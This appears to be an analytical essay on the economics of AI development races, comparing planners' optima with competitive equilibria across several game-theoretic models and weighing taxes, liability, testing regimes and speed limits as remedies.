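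In the four-actor example, how payoffs are compared across actors affects the planner's choice as well as the price of anarchy. If one actor's payoffs count three times as much, a planner who adds up the payoffs lets that actor go at a speed of 8.7 and holds the other three to 3.3. A planner who multiplies the payoffs keeps everyone at 6. Without a planner, all four would still race at 10, since none has a new reason to slow down.

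The method used to combine travellers' gains can change whether a policy seems to help or harm. Shilov and colleagues tested a toll on the congested link of a small network with two travellers. When they added the gains, the toll raised the price of anarchy from 1.055 to 1.086, so it seemed to do harm. When they multiplied the gains, the toll lowered it from 1.134 to 1.057. The toll made no difference for the traveller with the smaller gain. In a simulation of Zurich with 14,178 trips, the toll at which traffic was least efficient also depended on the method.

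The repair makes the assumptions visible, but someone still has to choose them. In the Zurich simulation, the researchers assumed high reservation costs because the travellers had no convenient alternative to the trip. Higher reservation costs bring the ratio of sums closer to 1, so even the repaired measure depends on a judgment about what people would otherwise do.

### The reference outcome in an AI race

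The original ratio of 1.8 uses an obvious baseline, a world without advanced AI, because everyone in the four-actor example gets 0 points if all speeds are zero. But no single actor can choose that world. A traveller who stays at home avoids the traffic jam, whereas a country that stops developing AI is still exposed to the AI of others. An actor that drops to a speed of zero while the other three race at 10 gets −40 points, losing 30 to the shared harm and 10 to the contest. Measured from −40, the optimum is worth 58 points and the race 50, so the ratio is only 1.16.

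The method of Shilov and colleagues also requires every possible outcome to be better for each participant than the reference outcome. A world without AI fails this condition because an actor that quits the race alone ends up worse off than it would be without AI. The current race fails too, since the gains in equilibrium would be zero and the ratio would be undefined. Extinction qualifies only if no possible future is worse, and some people think that certain futures, such as a permanent dictatorship, would be. Using extinction as the reference also produces the misleadingly low ratios described above.

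How to compare the parties' gains is no easier to settle. A planner could add up two companies' profits because both are in dollars. But the United States and China also care about security, which they have no shared unit for, and neither would accept the other's estimate of what a month's lead is worth. Multiplying the gains avoids that comparison but leaves open how much weight a company should get relative to a country of more than a billion people. For AI policy, the difference between the planner's optimum and the equilibrium, reported with the assumed value of extinction, is therefore more informative than any single ratio.

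### The argument for using the optimum as a benchmark

These problems weaken the ratio more than the idea behind it. Roughgarden and Tardos point out that it is particularly useful to know the loss from selfish behavior when carrying out the optimum is impossible or far too expensive. Applied to AI, the argument for using the optimum as a benchmark has four premises:

1. A model of what the actors want and can do makes it possible to calculate total welfare both in the race and at the first-best optimum, on the same scale.
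2. No treaty, tax or law can produce more welfare than the first-best optimum, because the planner could have chosen the same outcome.
3. The difference between the optimum and the race is therefore the most that any form of cooperation could add.
4. An effort to cooperate is worth making only if it costs less than it can be expected to gain.

The difference is therefore an upper limit on how much effort cooperation is worth, even if no one can carry out the optimum. In the four-actor example, the limit is 32 points for all four actors together. Negotiations with a one-in-four chance of producing a binding speed limit of 8, which would add 24 points, would be worth at most 6 points of effort.

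The second premise is true almost by definition, and the fourth is ordinary cost-benefit reasoning. Most of the doubt concerns the first. The calculation needs a value for extinction and must count everyone the race affects. A model that counts only the companies' payoffs, as Gan's common rule does, could set the limit far too low for the public.

The difference is only an upper limit on the gains from cooperation, so it is more informative when it is small. Governments can then conclude that even a perfect agreement would not be worth much effort. A large difference shows only that there is something to gain, and the part that actors can reach without enforcement may be much smaller. In the four-actor example that part is zero, because the race is the only equilibrium.

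The size of the gap also doesn't show how hard it is to close. *Cities at Play* (Gairing, Vetta and Zhao, 2026) describes a town with two neighborhoods that are both most pleasant when half full. One is slightly more attractive, so everybody moves there and it becomes overcrowded. In one version, welfare is 0.02 in equilibrium and 1.01 at the optimum, a ratio of about 50. Yet an investment of 0.02 in the emptier neighborhood brings people back and raises welfare to 1.02. The ratio is much lower in the four-actor example of an AI race, but closing that gap takes a rule that binds all four actors.

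The benchmark also doesn't determine who should do what. In Pigou's example, half of the drivers have to take the long road, and the calculation gives no reason to pick one half over the other. The drivers on the long road still need an hour, while the others get home in 30 minutes. In the four-actor example, the planner assigns every actor the same speed, but an actor that adopts it alone ends up worse off than in the race.

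## What models of the AI race say the gap is

Jones, Bostrom, and Growiec and Prettner solve only for the planner's optimum. Several economists have modelled the race itself, and Gan quantifies it most fully. With his baseline inputs, three racing labs face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, which a common rule would lower to 6 percent. In other models, the gap between the race and the optimum can disappear because companies respond to each other's restraint.

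### The cost of another month in Gan's model

Gan's model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab always spends 5 percent of its computing power on safety research and divides the rest between capability research and customers. That computing power doubles every six months whatever the lab decides, so even a slow lab eventually finishes the takeoff. Cutting the share for capability research from 50 to 25 percent lengthens the takeoff only from 18 months to about 22.

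A powerful system poses a danger every month it exists, and each step to a stronger system adds to the danger because nobody yet knows how the new one will behave. Safety research lowers both dangers, and a year of it cuts the hazard at every later stage by almost two-thirds. A lab that slows down therefore reaches each stage with more safety knowledge, but also spends more months there. In the baseline, the extra knowledge reduces the danger more than the extra months increase it. If safety research produced no useful knowledge, waiting would only prolong the exposure, and labs would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

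The commercial prize makes up half of the industry's total value. A lab that is a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning it, compared with one-third if all three are level.

Gan describes each way of setting the pace by its hurdle, which is how much safer another month of delay must make the industry before the labs accept it. In a level race, a single lab that delays by a month loses 2.75 percent of what it stands to gain, 0.25 percent from discounting and 2.5 percent from worse odds of winning the prize. Its delay reduces only the danger from its own system, which is a third of the industry's. It will therefore slow down only if a month's delay by everyone would lower the cumulative hazard by three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent, which would raise the chance of survival from 25 to about 27 percent.

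Under a common rule, all three labs wait together, so no lab's odds of winning change and the whole reduction in danger counts. The only loss from waiting a month is then the 0.25 percent from discounting. The smallest reduction in danger that would justify waiting is 33 times as large for a racing lab.

| Who sets the pace, and what they take into account | Hurdle, % a month | Share of computing power for research | Length of takeoff | Catastrophe risk |
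|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing labs | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing labs that count all the danger they add | 2.75 | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Racing labs whose speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

(The 37 months follow from Gan's formula for arrival dates.)

A research share of 0.06 percent is close to a halt, but the takeoff still ends in less than six years because computing power keeps doubling. If the common rule could delay arrival by at most 12 months, its best result would be a 30-month takeoff with a 47 percent risk. That would close 28 of the 69 percentage points of risk between the race and the unrestricted rule.

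Catastrophe is about 13 times as likely in the race as under the common rule (75 versus 5.8 percent), but survival is only about 3.8 times as likely under the rule as in the race (94 versus 25 percent). The price of anarchy is closer to the second ratio because the labs' payoffs are proportional to their chance of survival. It is about 3.3 after discounting the labs' total payoff under the rule for the extra 51 months of waiting.

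### The contest and the hazard externality

The order in which an economist removes the two forces matters in Gan's model, where they multiply each other, but not in the four-actor example, where they add. In Gan's model, a lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger it adds will accept three times as much danger as one that counts all of it, for any private gain, including a better chance at the prize.

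Removing the contest, so that speed no longer affects the prize, cuts the risk from 75 to 12 percent and closes 91 percent of the gap. If the labs instead begin to count all the danger they add, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest after that closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap. Gan reports the average of 91 and 39 percent, which is 65 percent, as the contest's share. It may matter more for policy that either change alone would close at least 61 percent of the gap.

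The contest's large share comes partly from how Gan set up the calculation. He assumed that racing labs put half of their computing power into research, then chose the strength of the contest that would make them do so. The contest therefore accounts for any speed that discounting and the hazard externality don't explain. He used no evidence on how much a head start is worth to a lab. The calibration couldn't distinguish labs that raced because their managers thought the danger was small from labs that raced for the prize.

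The split also changes with the level of danger. Gan repeated the calculations for a race with a 25 percent risk, the probability that the forecasting group Samotsvety gave in 2022 for a misaligned AI takeover by 2100. The common rule then lowers the risk to 3.8 percent, and the gap shrinks from 69 points to 21. Catastrophe is still more than six times as likely in the race as under the rule, but the rule makes survival only 1.28 times as likely. Removing the contest first closes 69 percent of the gap, and removing it second closes 20 percent, an average of 44 percent, so the hazard externality now accounts for more of the gap than the contest does.

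If the risk is below about 12 percent, the labs would put half of their computing power into research even without competition. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers that report median risks of 5 to 10 percent, but he argues that the risk in a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates.

Complete openness would remove both forces without a planner. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would move the whole industry closer to the danger. Each lab would then have the same reason to slow down as the industry does. Gan treats this as an ideal case. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and foreign competitors can also read what they publish.

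### How much of the gap is an assumption

The 18 months and the 75 percent are inputs to the model. Gan took them from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, along with the number of labs and the figure he used to set how quickly safety research produces results. These inputs are judgments about a scenario, and he presents them that way. The model calculates the other side of the comparison, the 69 months and 6 percent under a common rule.

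The risk under an unrestricted common rule stays between 3.5 and 10 percent in the cases that Gan tabulates, which vary the speed of takeoff and the productivity of safety research. The gap therefore depends mostly on the risk someone assumes for the race. If racing carries a 25 percent risk, the gap is about 20 percentage points, and if it carries a 75 percent risk, the gap is about 70.

The racing outcome also depends on how decisive the contest is. If Gan makes it half as decisive and keeps his other inputs the same, the labs cut research to 8 percent of their computing power and the risk falls to 49 percent. If he makes it twice as decisive, they put everything except the fixed safety share into research, and the risk rises to 81 percent. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model states racing to deploy a dangerous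 military technology. They likewise found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is more likely to decide the winner.

A second limit is that the common rule maximizes only the labs' joint profit, discounted at 3 percent a year. A planner would also count the people who die of ordinary causes while waiting for better medicine. Bostrom assumes the average person has 40 years left, which corresponds to a death rate of about 0.2 percent a month. If a successful takeoff ended most of those deaths, adding them to the discount rate would raise the hurdle from 0.25 to about 0.46 percent a month. With Gan's other inputs unchanged, the best takeoff would then last between 55 and 69 months, with a risk between 6 and 12 percent. Counting people who would gain little from AI but would die in a catastrophe would lower the hurdle. The social optimum could therefore be somewhat faster or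 slower than the labs' joint optimum, but it would come close to the speed of the race only if delay did much more harm than assumed here.

This is a working paper from November 2026. Gan used an AI system to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, and says he checked all of its output. His numerical tests confirm that no lab gains by leaving the equilibria he reports, but they do not rule out other equilibria. The calibration fails if the full-speed takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, because no strength of contest then makes labs settle on a research share of 50 percent. If the contest keeps its original strength, they race at the maximum.

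### When companies can respond to each other

In Gan's model, each lab chooses a research share once and keeps it, so no lab can reward a rival for slowing down or punish it for speeding up. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, allows two firms to do both. Two cutoffs in their model divide danger into low, intermediate and high levels, and coordination matters at the intermediate level.

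The firms face no danger as long as the frontier, meaning the capability of the more advanced firm, stays at or below a safety threshold that rises steadily as safety research and institutions improve. A firm that paces advances with this threshold, while a firm that races advances at full speed and takes the frontier further and further above it. A firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a rate β with its rival's. If the threshold rises at a fraction g of full speed, a firm that races instead of pacing gains an extra 1 − g units of capability per unit of time.

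When both firms race, each gains α from its own progress and loses β from its rival's, so racing together is better for both firms than pacing only if the danger is below (1 − g)(α − β). But if its rival is racing, a firm loses β whatever it does, so it keeps racing as long as the danger is below (1 − g)α. Between these two values, both firms would do better by pacing, yet each does best to race if the other is racing. This range has width (1 − g)β, so it exists only because each firm's progress hurts the other.

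Below the lower cutoff, the firms earn more by racing than by pacing, so from their point of view racing is not a failure to cooperate. The public might still prefer pacing, since the firms count only their own lost profits when they consider a disaster. Above the upper cutoff, a leader gains by slowing to the threshold for a while even if its rival keeps going, so pacing is the only one of the two patterns that remains an equilibrium.

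In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, the danger is equivalent to a constant hazard of 0.9, which falls between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. Two firms that start level at the safety threshold each earn 0.4 by pacing and 0.345 by racing, measured relative to their initial profits. Pacing earns them only 16 percent more, even though it avoids disaster entirely and racing is certain to end in disaster. The difference looks small because the firms discount the future heavily and do not count anyone else's losses. Whether this industry has a gap depends on which of the two equilibria the firms are in.

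Even where pacing is an equilibrium, firms may not reach it. If safety is already far behind the frontier, the leader would have to give up so much growth waiting for the threshold to catch up that it prefers to keep racing. Faster progress in safety lowers both cutoffs and makes restraint easier to sustain. But when the danger rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing remains an equilibrium at some levels of danger even if safety advances almost as fast as a racing firm.

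Secrecy also makes pacing harder. Companies use their newest models internally before anyone outside sees them, and Fudenberg and Koh model this as a fixed delay between development and release. If safety advances at half of full speed and the delay is six months, a firm that secretly starts to race gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival notices. At intermediate levels of danger, firms can sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough. At high levels they can sustain it however long the delay is, and at low levels they can't sustain it at all. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who follow a company's internal progress could shorten the delay. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit would shorten it only if rivals learned what they found.

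The same economists, Fudenberg and Koh, reach a less hopeful result in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), where restraint means stopping for good. Two firms advance at the same speed until each stops. Danger comes only from developing more advanced technology, so it ends when both have stopped. If the firms see each other's decisions immediately and know that both are rational, they will stop no earlier than a firm would if its rival had never started, and no later than a firm would if it always believed, wrongly, that its rival was about to stop.

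Neither of these points is a planner's optimum, because in both cases the firm ignores the profit its progress takes from the rival. Suppose each unit of technology raises a firm's own profit at a rate of 10 percent and lowers its rival's at a rate of 6 percent, while the hazard starts at zero and rises by one percentage point with every unit. Both bounds are then at 10 units, where the hazard equals a firm's private gain of 10 percent. If the firms could agree on a common stopping point, they would choose 4 units, where the hazard equals their joint gain of 4 percent. The total risk of disaster is 39 percent at 10 units and 8 percent at 4. Perfect information and mutual trust keep this race from going on forever, but most of the gap between its outcome and the planner's optimum remains.

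When a firm learns only slowly that its rival has stopped, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Every equilibrium leads to certain disaster when firms have little trust in each other's rationality, at least in the simplified case that Fudenberg and Koh solve.

### More firms, and a race for a losing prize

Adding competitors makes the race more dangerous in Gan's calculation. The risk is 53 percent with two labs and 75 percent with three. It is 81 percent with either four or five, because by then the labs have reached their maximum speed. These figures assume that each new lab brings its own computing power and that the industry's total danger at any given common speed doesn't depend on the number of labs. If every new lab instead adds its own danger, individual labs may slow down as more join, but total risk still rises in the cases he computed.

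Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach the same conclusion with a different model. In it, the industry has a fixed pool of resources, and each firm divides its share between speed and safety. When more firms share the pool, a larger fraction of it goes to speed, so AGI, if it arrives, is more likely to be catastrophic.

They also find a critical market size above which firms race even though they expect to lose money. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well take part and hope to win. In the four-actor example, the actors also race at a loss once the harm passes about 1.29 points per unit of speed, because an actor that stopped alone would lose even more.

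More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of catastrophe changes sign at the critical industry size. In an industry with few competitors, extra computing power can make AI safer because firms use some of it for safety. The planner's optimum alone would not show this, because it does not describe how firms would divide their resources.

These economists are more hopeful than Gan about what one company can achieve. According to UChicago News, a firm that convincingly commits to slowing down should lead its competitors to slow down too, which may leave them all better off. In Gan's baseline, rivals slow down only partly, and one lab's restraint achieves about a quarter of what the same rule would achieve if it bound every lab.

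### Does a larger catastrophe deter anyone?

In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, the race ends if the danger is great enough. By contrast, Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of the catastrophe makes no difference once a race is under way. Tan describes a "suicide region" in which two rational players deploy AGI even though they expect to lose by doing so.

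Let V be the value of AGI, I the cost of deploying it, and π the probability that it is safe. If it is unsafe, each player loses D. The player who deploys first gets a share 1 − S of the value, and the follower gets S. Their expected payoffs are

- leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

A player deploys as soon as leading is worth at least as much as following. The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it cancels, and the players deploy once V reaches I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is. A planner who adds up the two players' payoffs counts the loss to each and waits until V reaches (I + 2(1 − π)D)/π.

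Suppose deployment costs 10, AGI is safe with a probability of 90 percent, a catastrophe costs each player 100, and the winner takes everything. The players deploy when AGI is worth 11.1. At that value, the leader and the follower each expect to lose 10, so the leader gains nothing by waiting. The planner would wait until AGI is worth 33.3.

Tan states that competing players always deploy earlier than the planner would, but the proof covers only the winner-takes-all case, in which the follower's share S is close to zero. When the follower receives more, the players have less reason to be first and wait longer. Tan later derives the share at which they deploy exactly when the planner would, S* = (1 − π)D/(I + 2(1 − π)D), which is one-third in the example. If the follower gets 40 percent, the players wait until AGI is worth 55.6, while the planner would deploy at 33.3, so competition makes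 them deploy too late.

The claim therefore holds only when the follower's share is below S*. This may not restrict the claim much for extinction, because S* approaches one-half as the catastrophe gets larger. If D is 1,000 in the example, S* is 48 percent, and the players deploy too early unless the follower gets nearly as much as the leader. The exception matters more for disasters that people would survive and for markets in which a late company can still do well.

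The cancellation depends on a stronger assumption. Tan compares leading with following at a single moment, which assumes that the rival would immediately deploy an equally risky system if the player held back. If holding back delayed deployment, safety research would have more time to raise π, and a larger D would be a reason to wait. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can obtain such a delay because each can observe and respond to the other's restraint. Tan contrasts the cancellation result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint becomes stable when the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan attributes the difference to their model applying before a race begins.

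The catastrophe term also stops canceling when each player thinks its own AGI is safer than its rival's. The race then speeds up, and the more a player fears a catastrophe, the earlier it deploys. Suppose a player in the winner-takes-all example believes that its own AGI has a 90 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has an 85 percent chance. Deploying first then appears to the player to prevent an expected loss of 5, so it will deploy when AGI is worth 5.6 instead of 11.1.

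### What nobody has measured

In each model, a company weighs its own gain from speed against its own loss from a catastrophe, and these differ from the group's gains and losses. The difference generally grows when the prize depends more on being first and, in models where the number of firms varies, when there are more competitors. Danger itself restrains the race in Gan's model, where a racing lab would slow down if a month's delay added enough safety, and in Fudenberg and Koh's, but not in Tan's.

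None of these models compares the race with a full first-best optimum. Their benchmarks, including Gan's common rule, count only the players in the race.

The quantities that determine the size of the gap are also assumptions in every model. Nobody has estimated from data how much a month's lead is worth to a lab, how quickly safety research lowers the hazard, or how much the hazard rises with speed. The value of a lead could be partly measurable, since companies release competing models every few weeks and their revenues and market shares change in response. Evidence on safety research is harder to interpret, because progress on today's failures may not carry over to more capable systems. There is no track record from which to estimate the hazard of a global catastrophe, so any number for it will have to come from judgment.

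## The optimum as a basis for taxes on risky AI development

Economists' old remedy for harm that companies ignore is to charge them for it. A Pigouvian tax sets the charge equal to the harm that one more unit of an activity does to others, measured at the optimum. Most economists consider it the best way to regulate firms that harm bystanders, according to *Toward a Pigouvian State* (2015). Companies still choose how fast to develop AI, but they slow down because the tax makes going fast cost more. To set the right tax, the government first needs a fair idea of what the planner would do.

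### Deriving the rate

Suppose a developer working at speed x gains b(x) and does harm h(x) to others. A planner would choose the speed x* at which the extra gain from going faster equals the extra harm, so b′(x*) = h′(x*). The developer ignores the harm to others and speeds up until b′(x) = 0. With a tax of t per unit of speed, it stops where b′(x) = t, so it chooses x* if the tax equals the extra harm at that speed, t = h′(x*).

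In the four-actor example, when one actor goes one unit faster, the others lose a total of 3 points from shared harm and 1 point in the contest, so the right tax is 4 points per unit of speed. At speed x, the actor's gain from going faster is then 10 − x − 4 per unit, so it chooses a speed of 6, as the planner would. With a tax of 3, which covers only the shared harm, it chooses 7. If the government returns the revenue in equal shares, each actor ends up with 17.5 points at speed 7, compared with 18 at the optimum and 10 in the race.

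The tax rate is easy to find here because each unit of speed does the same harm at every speed. Suppose instead that each actor loses S²/80 points, where S is the sum of all four speeds. When each actor's speed is 10, one more unit still takes 1 point from every actor, so the race doesn't change, and a government that measured the harm during the race would again set a tax of 4. But the planner would choose a speed of about 7.1, where one more unit takes only 0.7 points from each actor. The right tax is therefore about 3.1, and a tax of 4 would slow the actors too much, to 6.4.

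Gan's figures imply a much larger error. In his model, a month's delay by all three labs is worth 8.3 percent in reduced hazard when they race, but only 0.25 percent at the pace of the common rule. To slow racing labs to that pace, a government would have to charge each lab about 2.7 percent of its potential gain for each month sooner it arrives. About 2.5 points of this charge would offset the labs' incentive to beat each other, and less than 0.2 would cover the harm to the other labs. A government that based the charge on the harm measured in the race would set it at about 8 percent, and labs would then lose by speeding up even if AI posed no danger.

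### Paying for the contest

A tax that covers only the danger leaves companies with a reason to race for the prize. How much this matters depends on how strong the contest is. In the four-actor example, the tax of 3 closes 94 percent of the welfare gap between the race and the optimum. A tax achieves less in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi 2026), a preliminary paper that has not been peer reviewed. In that paper, two firms choose when to release a model that becomes better and safer with time, and the first to release gets 70 percent of the market. Without a tax, they release at time 0.38, while the planner would wait until 2.64. A tax based on the safety harm delays the release only to 0.78 and closes 54 percent of the welfare gap.

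Part of that shortfall comes from the way Qi levies the tax. Each firm's bill is proportional to its market share, so when two firms split the market evenly, each pays for only half of the harm it causes. With Qi's other numbers unchanged, charging each firm for all of its harm would close about 60 percent of the gap. The rest remains because both firms still want to be first. In this model, the optimum can be reached with a minimum standard that forbids release before the planner's date.

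A government could add a charge for the contest between labs for customers, but this would be harder to justify than a charge for danger. In the models, a lab that wins customers from a rival adds nothing to total welfare. In a real market, this rivalry can also lower prices and improve products. The planner would subtract from the charge both those gains and any benefits to people outside the industry. The tax would therefore equal the net harm to others, and it would become a subsidy if the benefits were larger than the harm.

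### A national or a global rate

The tax of 4 is based on losses to all four actors. A government that controls two of them and cares only about their welfare would count just the harm each does to the other, which is 1 point of shared harm and a third of a point in the contest, so it would set a tax of 1⅓ per unit. A government with a single actor would set no tax, since all the harm to others falls abroad.

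| Policy | Payoff to each taxed actor, revenue returned | Payoff to each untaxed actor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | – | 10 | 40 |
| One government taxes its two actors at 1⅓ | 10.9 | 13.6 | 48.9 |
| One government taxes its two actors at 4 | 7.3 | 20.7 | 56 |
| Two governments each tax their two actors at 1⅓ | 14.4 | – | 57.8 |
| All four pay 4 | 18 | – | 72 |

When only one government charges the global rate, it does the world more good than it would by charging the national rate, but its own actors end up worse off than in the race. If both governments follow their national interest, they close just over half of the gap.

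The United States has had the same argument about the social cost of carbon, the damage that agencies assign to each extra ton of carbon dioxide when they weigh a rule's costs and benefits. The Obama administration counted damage worldwide. The first Trump administration counted only damage within the United States, which cut the figure to about a seventh, and the Biden administration returned to the global figure. Supporters of a domestic figure argue that a government answers to its own citizens, who bear the cost of its rules. Supporters of a global figure reply that every country loses if all ignore the damage they do abroad, and that a country that counts this damage can more credibly ask others to do the same. The table supports both arguments, because the global rate benefits the actors only if the other side adopts it too.

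The choice between a national tax rate and one that values all lives equally may matter less for extinction risk than for carbon, because the harm to a single large country is already enormous. At $10 million per life, the value Jones uses, the deaths of about 340 million Americans would be a $3.4 quadrillion loss. A training run that raised the probability of extinction by 0.01 percentage points would do $340 billion of expected harm to Americans alone. Valuing all lives equally would make the rate about 24 times as high, but the national rate would already stop any run that the developer didn't expect to be hugely profitable. This assumes that stopping the run removes the danger. If a foreign rival did the same run a few months later, a government would gain much less by stopping its own company.

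### What the government would measure

Governments cannot directly measure the speed of AI development or the danger it adds, so they would have to tax something related to them. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) lists electricity use at data centres, carbon emissions, and the number of computing operations each company uses. It also discusses the "token tax" that Korinek and Lockwood proposed in 2025 on the text and other output that AI companies sell. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) point out that utilities already measure electricity, but that separating AI from other uses of a data centre is much harder. They add that when a harm is hard to reverse and arises in production, a tax should fall close to the activity that causes it, before products reach customers.

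None of these measures matches the danger in Gan's model. A tax on all computing power would charge safety research at the same rate as the research that creates the danger. A token tax would fall on sales to customers and leave capability research untaxed, so it might encourage a lab to move computing power from customers to research. A tax on large training runs would be better aimed, but in Gan's baseline only half of the danger comes from developing stronger systems, while the rest comes from having a powerful system in use.

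Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, examine what happens when a higher price applies to all computing power. Companies buy it and divide it between performance, which improves their chance of winning a contest, and safety, which lowers the risk of a disaster that hurts everyone. Let X_p be the computing power spent on performance and X_s the amount spent on safety. A company's safety level is then proportional to

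X_s^α × X_p^(−θβ).

The exponent α measures how strongly safety responds to safety spending, β how strongly performance responds to performance spending, and θ how much harder a better-performing system is to make safe. When the price rises, companies buy less for both purposes. If all companies are identical, safety improves only if θβ is greater than α, meaning that performance spending lowers safety by more than the same percentage increase in safety spending raises it. (The paper's introduction states the condition the other way round, but the formal claim and the worked cases agree on this version.)

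Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a higher price leads a company to halve both kinds of spending. Its odds of avoiding a disaster then rise by 19 percent if θ is 1.5 but fall by 16 percent if θ is 0.5. Jensen and colleagues checked their claims by solving many numerical cases, which is weaker than a proof. Nobody has measured the three exponents for dangerous AI systems, so a government that taxed computing power would not know in advance whether the tax would make the race safer, even if it slowed the race down.

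In the same model, tax breaks for careful companies don't reliably improve safety. A very large subsidy to one company works, because a company that pays little enough for computing power can outspend all its rivals on performance and still afford a high level of safety. But a smaller subsidy to a company that is only somewhat more careful than its rival often lowers overall safety, partly because the rival becomes less careful to keep up.

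Taxing risk directly would avoid having to choose a substitute for it, but would require measuring the risk. Faivre and Cen describe the probability of a catastrophe and the expected harm as inherently speculative. An evaluator can record whether a model helps with a cyberattack in a test, but turning that result into a probability of disaster takes judgment. With the value of life used above, an error of a thousandth of a percentage point in that probability would change the tax by $34 billion.

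### Damage that nobody can collect

A government could avoid estimating the risk by charging for damage after it happens. This is how liability law works, and Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, finds that liability outperforms restrictions imposed in advance in many scenarios. It has a clear weakness for catastrophes, since a company can't pay more than it owns and no court would exist to collect after an extinction. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion releases a model with a 1 percent chance of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 trillion, but the company's expected payment is at most $10 billion.

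Disagreement about the risk weakens liability even when companies can pay. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model a single developer that can release an AI system to everyone, test it on a limited number of users first, or withdraw it. If the developer and the regulator hold the same beliefs about the danger, a tax equal to the actual damage leads the developer to do what the planner would do. If the developer is more optimistic, the tax is too weak. For example, a release might earn $1 billion and, by the regulator's estimate, cause $2 billion of harm. A developer that expects a tenth of that harm expects to pay $200 million in tax, so it goes ahead with the release.

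The regulator could instead charge for the expected harm in advance, using its own estimate. This can prevent the harmful release, but an optimistic developer still tests the system on more people than the planner would, because it expects the test to go well and so overvalues the chance to release the system later. The regulator could correct the tax for this if it knew what the developer believed. But the correction makes optimists pay more, so a developer would pretend to be pessimistic if asked.

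In this model, Guerreiro and colleagues reach the planner's optimum with testing and approval. The regulator limits the number of users in the test, then approves the system or orders its withdrawal based on the results. The regulator doesn't need to know the developer's beliefs, and the method still works when the developer can't owe more than its sales revenue. A tax could achieve the same result only if it were abrupt enough to take the developer's revenue whenever the developer departed from the planner's choice, which would make it a prohibition in effect.

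The regulator still needs the optimum, because it derives both the size of the test and the threshold for approval from the planner's problem. It also relies on its own beliefs, so a regulator that overestimated or underestimated the risk would fully enforce the wrong policy. The model has only one developer, and therefore no race, and it assumes that the developer can withdraw a system after release. If a release is permanent, as it would be in many of the worst scenarios for AI, the regulator can do no more than approve systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm and forbid the rest.

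A uniform tax on AI can also fail because the harm from misuse differs between sectors. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a new technology that spreads through many sectors while society learns how dangerous it is. Companies that don't bear all the damage adopt it too fast. A uniform rule helps but generally doesn't restore the planner's optimum. If misuse does 2 points of harm in one sector and 8 in another, a tax of 5 on both is too high in the first and too low in the second. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that Acemoglu and Lensman's tentative answer was a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions on its use in particular sectors.

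The planner adopts the technology gradually. When the potential damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster technical progress makes the planner adopt it more slowly. In that case, it would be a mistake for a government to respond to faster-than-expected AI progress by lowering its tax to speed up adoption.

### A price or a limit

A government that knew everything the planner knows could reach the optimum in the four-actor example with either a tax of 4 or a speed limit of 6. In "Prices vs. Quantities" (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman asked which instrument does better when the government is unsure what compliance will cost companies. With a tax, the government sets the price of speed but can't be sure how fast companies will go, whereas a limit fixes the speed regardless of what compliance costs.

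His condition compares two slopes. Slowing down has a marginal cost, which is the benefit a company gives up with each unit of speed, and a marginal benefit, which is the harm avoided. If C is the slope of the marginal cost, B the slope of the marginal benefit (both as positive numbers), and σ² the variance of the government's error about the cost, the advantage of a tax over a limit is approximately

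σ²(C − B)/(2C²).

The tax is better when C is greater than B, and the limit is better when B is greater. In the second case, the harm from each extra unit of speed rises steeply, so a small error in the tax can let companies reach speeds that do great damage.

The four-actor example shows both cases. Suppose the actors' benefit from each unit of speed is equally likely to be 2 points higher or 2 points lower than the government expected, and only the actors find out which. In the original example, one more unit of speed always does 4 points of harm in total. In a steeper version, it does no harm when everyone goes at speed 5, 4 points at speed 6, and 8 points at speed 7.

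| | Constant harm per unit | Steeply rising harm |
|---|---|---|
| Planner's speed, low or high benefit | 4 or 8 | 5.6 or 6.4 |
| Speed with a tax of 4 | 4 or 8 | 5 or 7 |
| Speed with a limit of 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Average loss per actor with the tax | 0 | 0.9 |
| Average loss per actor with the limit | 2 | 0.4 |

With constant harm, the tax leads to the planner's optimum in both cases, even though the government never learns the benefit. With steeply rising harm, the tax more than doubles the average loss. The loss would be even larger if the actors didn't bear a quarter of the rising harm themselves.

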